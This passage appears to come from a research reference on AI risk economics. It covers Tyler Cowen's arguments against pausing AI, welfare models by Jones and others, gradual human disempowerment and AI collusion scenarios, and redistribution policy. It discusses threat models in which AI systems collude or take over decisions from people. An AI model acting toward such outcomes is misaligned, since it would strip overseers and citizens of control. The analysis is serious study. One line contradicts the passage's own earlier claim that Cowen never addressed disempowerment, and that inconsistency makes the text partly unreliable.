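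Cowen's complaint that the pessimists had little peer-reviewed research behind them was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because Jones's article has since appeared in an economics journal. But the article calculates how much risk would be worth accepting without estimating how much risk there is, so it doesn't resolve his complaint.

### Rivals and regulators

Cowen's most technical contribution is a short blog post from July 2023 about a model by Acemoglu and Lensman that favors adopting AI gradually, sector by sector. He was pleased that someone was finally working out which assumptions a case for slowing AI might need, and he named three considerations that would strengthen the case for speed.

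Early adoption, especially if selective, may help people learn about the technology. That would contradict the model's assumption that the pace of learning doesn't depend on use, but it is a stronger argument for early trials than for rapid adoption everywhere.

Cowen also argues that rival nations may have "less aligned" values and less reliable safety procedures. In the model, a single planner controls all adoption, so a sector without AI faces none of its dangers. But if a rival adopted AI, the planner could refuse it and still suffer the disaster.

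He adds that a central regulator might make AI riskier, for example by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Cowen would also drop the model's assumption that the planner's choices can't affect how likely a disaster is, only how much of the economy it would damage. More generally, he wants economists to explain how serious harms arise from the decisions of many separate people and firms, instead of taking the risk as given.

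None of this addresses irreversibility, the chance that a sector can't switch back from AI, which is the model's only reason to wait. If every sector could switch back, the planner would adopt AI as soon as it was more productive. Learning from early use is also less valuable if people can't act on what they learn.

Cowen's point about rivals is the strongest of his three, but whether it holds depends on numbers he doesn't give. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from an American AI from 4 percent to 3 percent, but would also give a careless rival, whose AI carries an 8 percent risk, a one-in-five chance of building it first. The overall risk would still be 4 percent. If the pause were shorter than the American lead, the rival would have little chance of overtaking, and the risk would fall. Mowshowitz adds that even if racing is the safer choice, it may still be extremely dangerous, and that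 assuming cooperation is impossible makes the race worse.

This disagreement continued in late 2026. Dario Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible and try hard for a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as competition with China allowed.

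Cowen has kept to his position. The Free Press's *Tyler Cowen* page summarizes his March 2026 column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, as saying that America's enemies won't slow AI down. In the podcast interview *AI With a Western Soul* (The Long Game, 2026), he described the smartest AIs as very Western and called this arguably the biggest soft-power win in history. But in *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he wrote that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself." He had the United States in mind and cited the Vietnam War. If he's right, winning the race doesn't make AI safe, and the case for racing depends on how well Americans can restrain their own government.

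### Growth for the distant future

Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* makes a philosophical case that societies should aim for the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain, within limits set by nearly absolute human rights. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, he says the discount rate on well-being should be about zero, so a person's distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. On this view, growth matters enormously because it compounds. He says that if our ancestors had accepted growth one percentage point lower for the past thousand years, we would all be in extreme poverty.

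That example involves a permanent reduction in growth, whereas a one-year delay to AI only postpones growth and extinction ends it.

Cowen told Wiblin that technology might make life twice as good, but not a hundred times better, and that he expects humanity to last for centuries, not 50,000 years. If AI immediately doubled the quality of life and humanity then lasted another 500 years, people would lose the equivalent of one year of ordinary life from a one-year delay and 1,000 years from extinction. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the extinction risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which is close to the figure from Jones's model with growth alone. If humanity could last 50,000 years, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points would be enough.

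A low discount rate supports caution when the danger is extinction. It supports speed only if slowing AI would lower growth for a very long time or leave humanity exposed to something worse. Cowen's expectation of a fairly short human future weakens this case for caution because, like discounting for other economists, it reduces the weight he gives to the distant future. But he also hopes that AI will reduce other existential risks. If it did, humanity could expect to last longer, and surviving the arrival of AI would matter even more.

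Cowen has never treated growth as the only goal. He agreed with Wiblin that one of the book's key questions is how to make civilization more stable. The limits that rights place on pursuing growth might also favor caution, since developers of a dangerous AI would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. But nearly every technology puts someone at risk without their consent, so rights can't rule out all such risks. Cowen's March 2023 essay doesn't discuss which ones they should rule out.

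### Slow institutions and the cost of delay

Cowen predicts in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, though he calls this "very much a guess." He attributes the slow pace to limits in the rest of the economy, not to weak AI. Sectors that are slow to change, such as government and education, already make up much of the economy, and their share tends to grow as other sectors become more efficient. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still have to approve them. And where people and AI work together, the people soon become the weakest part of the team. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which took up to 40 years, but not fast enough to transform the economy in a few years.

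Cowen hasn't changed his mind much since. In *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reports him saying in May that 40 to 50 percent of the US economy will be "very slow to adjust" and that growth will rise from 2 percent to 2.5 percent.

Under this forecast, delaying AI seems to do little harm. In Jones's model with γ = 2, raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent justifies an extinction risk of at most about 0.8 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when AI brings 10 percent growth. Even with log utility, the cutoff is only about 3.4 percent. At an extinction risk of 0.5 percent and γ = 2, postponing Cowen's boost by a year is about as bad as losing five days of ordinary life, while postponing 10 percent growth is as bad as losing more than five weeks.

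Longer lives could restore the case for developing AI quickly, since halving mortality justifies a large risk in Jones's model even without faster growth. Cowen expects people to live much longer eventually, but he told the DeepMind audience that he doesn't believe AI will cure everything in a few years. If drug approval is the bottleneck, reforming it might save more lives in the near term than getting a better AI model a few months sooner.

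Cowen's argument also implies, though he doesn't say so, that pausing frontier AI development would do less harm than keeping existing AI out of the economy. He writes that much of the extra intelligence of newer models goes to waste when they work with people. If so, companies and agencies could spend a pause learning to use the models they already have. He could reply that institutions adapt only under pressure from new technology, so a pause would slow them down too. That is possible, but his list of bottlenecks doesn't show it.

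### What he says about human influence

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Cowen dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world, partly because it "doesn't think" (quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*). He has since become much more impressed with AI. In May 2025, he and Avital Balwit, Anthropic's chief of staff, published an essay on how AI will change what it means to be human, in which they asked what will be left "for our species to do" (quoted in Lee Rainie's *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human*, 2025).

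Most of Cowen's answers concern work, status and meaning. He doesn't expect mass unemployment, but he thinks lawyers, consultants and academics will lose standing, while charm, initiative and physical presence will count for more. He applies the same idea to his own field in a March 2026 monograph. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), he laments in the last chapter that economists' intuitions no longer seem to work. These losses fall on particular groups, which can lose status without the public as a whole losing control of its government.

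In the DeepMind talk, Cowen says a government might absorb AI and become a "super government," but he thinks it more likely that governments and AI will compete, clash and depend on each other without settling who is in charge. He calls the result "not narrowly democratic in the traditional sense" and isn't sure it will be good. He expects people to spend much of their political lives arguing about where legitimate authority lies. He says AI will be better at this than they are, but he doesn't think people will simply leave the argument to AI.

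A search of Cowen's work found no direct discussion of a gradual loss of human influence and no comment on the pacing proposals of autumn 2026. The abstract of Bostrom's timing paper appeared on his blog in February with no opinion on it. In the July talk, he expected political movements to try to slow or stop AI but doubted that they could succeed for long, because developers can work from other countries and a more productive technology is hard to keep out of the market. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with his confidence that people will keep the debate about authority for themselves. If competition forces businesses to use AI wherever it does better, it may put similar pressure on governments and political parties.

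## Whether the models can represent a gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of their economies and governments without any disaster, because AI does more and more of the work that keeps them running. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions can't run without people. A government needs its citizens' labor, taxes and consent, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, much of that need disappears. States funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to care what citizens think. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which shapes what they want. Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that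 grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and opinions.

Humans could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it or AI systems seeking power, because anyone who keeps slower, costlier humans in charge loses ground to competitors who don't. Kulveit and colleagues call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe. They use "existential" more broadly than Jones does, since people could survive such a loss.

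Oil states are a common comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries whose governments have little incentive to look after their people because most of their revenue comes from oil. The paper says most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so they resemble a future in which people stay comfortable but lose influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil income alone doesn't determine the outcome.

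### Is it a separate danger?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a gradual loss of human influence is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a few people end up with most of the power. Wages may vanish, he argues, but people will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He also can't see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but every human loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

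Whether the last few dozen people keep control makes little difference to almost everyone else, though, so a planner who adds up the well-being of billions would record nearly the same loss either way. Davidson's objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because limiting the power of a small elite is a different task from aligning AI.

It is also unclear whom an aligned AI would obey. A system that faithfully serves a ministry might put the ministry's interests ahead of the minister's or the public's.

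Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that society can respond to a gradual problem as it appears. The second point is reassuring only if people keep the means to respond. Strikes, for example, have little force once employers don't need the workers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people will respond sooner than that. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that worsens the danger, and show society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organize and fight over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because they react to what they think is coming. Such resistance would make a smooth decline less likely. But he doesn't estimate how often it would succeed, and it has the best chance while people's work still matters.

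Some critics accept that human influence may decline but deny that this would be bad. The English aristocracy lost power during the Industrial Revolution, yet many aristocrats still lived well, and most other people became better off. If AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, a world run mainly by AI might be better overall. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, sees the same history as a warning. He told Rob Wiblin that the aristocrats owned all the land and had all the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

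Both readings are fair, but the aristocrats' comfortable decline is weak evidence about how people would fare if they lost power to machines. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food, laws and courts as they did, whereas machines need none of these.

### What the frameworks record

Under Jones's model, the critics who see no harm would be right, because well-being depends only on consumption and survival. Two countries with the same incomes and death rates get the same score, even if the citizens of only one can vote out their government. A rich, long-lived population would therefore count as a success even if it had no influence at all.

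The model can represent a loss of influence that later makes people poor or shortens their lives, if a modeler adds those effects. Even then, longer lives can outweigh a large loss of consumption. Suppose AI halved mortality but permanently cut everyone's consumption to half of today's level. Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, welfare would be 333, higher than the 325 of a world without AI that kept growing at 2 percent.

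Jones raises the issue in his February 2026 slides by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" The calculation that follows treats AI risk as a chance of dying.

Acemoglu and Lensman come closer to representing a gradual loss of human influence, since the damage in their model can be partial and can include harm to democracy. But the damage comes from a disaster on a particular date, and they assume, mostly for simplicity, that the chance of a disaster doesn't depend on how widely people use AI.

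Both assumptions fail for a gradual loss of human influence, which comes from using AI and may never involve a single event that shows everyone something has gone wrong. In their example, after 40 years without a disaster, the planner is almost certain that none is coming, and AI is in nearly every sector. If the harm were growing dependence on AI, the planner would become more confident that AI was safe as the harm got worse.

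Their model could better represent a gradual loss of human influence if irreversibility grew with use. In their example it stays at 50 percent. If it rose to 100 percent over the first 16 years, it would cancel all the reassurance gained from seeing no disaster in that time. The planner would also need a sign of harm to watch for besides the disaster itself.

Contrary to the earlier statement, Cowen has discussed the disempowerment argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he calls it one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is "very far from convinced." He questions whether humans were ever in control. He expects AI to stay cheap and widely owned, and notes that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely unites against anyone except extreme criminals. He predicts "checks and balances forever" and thinks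 a serious model of worldwide collusion among AIs would show that it is unlikely.

That forecast is hard to reconcile with the same writer's advice to treat every specific scenario as unlikely. If nobody can foresee where AI leads, we can't be sure the checks will last. The comparison with a lone individual is also weak, because laws that protect one person usually protect millions of others who work, vote and pay taxes. Whole groups that lacked that kind of leverage, such as slaves and serfs, have suffered badly without a worldwide conspiracy against them.

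The post implies that evidence of AIs colluding against people would change Cowen's mind. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a process driven by competition, so that evidence might never appear. Financial markets, which he has used as a test for danger, wouldn't help much either. Replacing workers with cheaper AI raises profits, so share prices could rise as people lost influence. More useful signs would be governments that get most of their revenue from AI, or agencies that can no longer do their work without it. Cowen hasn't said whether either would change his mind. He already expects politics to become less democratic in the traditional sense and still favors going ahead.

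### Adding a loss of influence to the calculation

Jones's formula needs only one more term to include this harm. Let L be the share of well-being that people lose each year because they no longer have a say in how society runs. Deploying AI then raises expected welfare if

(1 − δ) × (1 − L) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

where δ is the one-time extinction risk and U is total welfare, as before. The term L and the results below are this reference's own arithmetic, using Jones's calibration with γ = 2. With no extinction risk, these are the permanent losses that would exactly cancel the gain from AI:

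| What AI brings | Loss starts at adoption | Loss starts in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 29% | 45% |

The figures for a loss that starts at adoption match Jones's cutoffs for extinction, because for this planner a certain loss of 4.9 percent of all well-being is just as bad as a 4.9 percent chance of losing everything. A 10 percent chance of losing about half of all well-being would be equally bad.

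For an American with average consumption today, a 4.9 percent fall in well-being is as bad as losing about 23 percent of consumption, and a 29 percent fall is as bad as losing almost two-thirds. So a fairly modest loss of influence could outweigh faster growth, but if AI also doubles life expectancy, the loss would have to be severe to outweigh the benefits.

Extinction risk reduces the amount of other harm that AI's benefits can outweigh. At an extinction risk of 4 percent, AI that only raises growth isn't worth deploying if L is above 0.9 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the limit on L is 26 percent.

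The result also depends on whether people can regain their influence. If they lost it in year 30 and regained it in year 60, the loss in between would have to reach about 19 percent to cancel the gain from growth alone. If mortality were also halved, a 30-year loss would cancel the gain only if it made life worse than death.

The earlier results on delay also apply here. If AI would lower people's well-being by 4 percent from the start, a year's delay would have to reduce that loss by as many percentage points to be worthwhile as it would have to reduce a 4 percent extinction risk. To achieve that reduction, governments would have to use the year to change who owns AI, who pays taxes or which decisions stay with people.

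Nobody knows how large L is. Economists infer the value of survival from choices such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, but no similar market exists for a share in running society. A single vote almost never decides an election, so the amount someone would accept for their vote is a poor guide to the harm of everyone losing theirs at once. Millions of migrants have moved to rich countries where they can't vote, which suggests that many people will trade influence for income, though most of these migrants can reverse that choice by going home.

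There is also a risk of counting the same harm twice. If losing influence leads to lower pay or worse medicine, those effects belong in consumption and mortality, and L should cover only what remains. For people who live under cruel or incompetent governments, L could be negative. And if AI shapes what people want, they may say they are content after losing something they would once have fought to keep, so asking them later wouldn't reliably measure L.

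### The nearest formal attempts

Growiec and Prettner mention gradual disempowerment in their model of AI and existential risk, but they don't measure it. They multiply well-being at each date t by M(t), the probability that humanity is still alive then, so M(t) doesn't capture a loss of influence that humanity survives.

In one of their scenarios, which cites Kulveit and colleagues, side effects including loss of agency and purpose build up as the economy grows. In the equations, these side effects raise the yearly chance of extinction, but people who have lost their influence and are still alive get as much well-being from their consumption as anyone else.

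Their overall probability of doom also includes permanent disempowerment. If it happens at once, they score it at zero, the same as extinction. Yet in their best outcome, an aligned AI takes over all the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Measured by L, people without control lose either everything or nothing, depending on whether the AI is aligned. A future in which people live well but mind having no say falls between the two.

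Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions would hold back the economy, so a true growth explosion requires AI to take over. If so, a planner can't choose very fast growth and a small L separately, because the growth depends on people giving up control. The formula with L leaves out this dependence.

Their numbers are a poor guide to how large L may be. With γ = 1.5, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, they find that society should accept at most about a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. A permanent 0.28 percent loss of well-being would therefore cancel the gain too. But their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence and already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible well-being. The 47,000 looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence.

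The research organization RAND has tried to measure influence itself. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) looks at which groups can settle a decision, and proposes tracking how this power is distributed, how small a deciding group can be and who belongs to it.

On a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten possible deciding groups. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those groups is entirely human. If they take three, people can't pass anything without an AI's vote, and the AIs can outvote them. Moon and Boudreaux also count it as a loss of influence if people keep all five seats but an AI chooses which proposals reach them.

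In their model, the process ends when a single smallest group can decide everything. That group could be one human ruler, so the measure can also detect the concentration of power that Davidson worries about.

The RAND model doesn't measure how much worse life is for people with less influence, so it can't provide a value for L. But it could help with what Acemoglu and Lensman leave out, because a planner who tracked these measures would have evidence of a slow loss without waiting for a disaster. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether organizations could go back to human decision-making, which is close to measuring irreversibility. Counting formal seats can still overstate human influence, since an official may approve whatever an AI recommends.

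### Who could demand a share of the wealth

Jones argues that even if people lose their wages, an economy transformed by AI would be rich enough to look after everyone. He says in the February slides that the pie available for redistribution would be "enormous," and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. He is probably right that there would be enough money. He lists political economy and inequality among the things to prepare for, but doesn't explain why those who control the money would share it.

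A later paper he co-wrote, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), shows how quickly the question could arise. It works through three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, economic growth reaches 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. These figures imply that workers as a group would earn about 1 percent less than without AI, while income from capital would be about 80 percent higher.

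The paper says the ways people receive resources may need to change. It also says it leaves out catastrophic risks and political economy, so it can show who earns the money but not who decides what happens to it.

Capital belongs to far fewer people than labor does. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, report US inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. The Gini score is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public stock. They expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of physical capital, including computing hardware and robots. They favor a basic income funded by taxes on capital, or "universal basic capital," which gives everyone a share of the capital itself.

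Growiec and colleagues find that these policies could reduce inequality in a world with aligned AI. Their equations take the tax rates as given, so the results don't show that a government would choose those rates. A basic income depends on governments continuing to pay it. Shares in capital give people a claim of their own, but courts and governments still have to enforce it. Someone who lost their savings in a fully automated economy could not go back to work, as people can today.

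*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more confident, saying that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." People in many countries seem likely to keep the legal right to vote, but it is less clear whether their votes would still influence a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model of the trade-offs among redistribution, regulation of automation and repression. In this model, automation and repression are complements, so more of one makes the other more attractive. If so, the people who most need redistribution may also find it harder to demand.

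The order of events could therefore matter more than total economic output. *Token Taxes* proposes that governments tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that AI models process, and that they pass the law before they lose the incentive to do so. Broad ownership of AI capital would face the same deadline, because both policies are easier to win while companies still need workers and governments still need workers' taxes.
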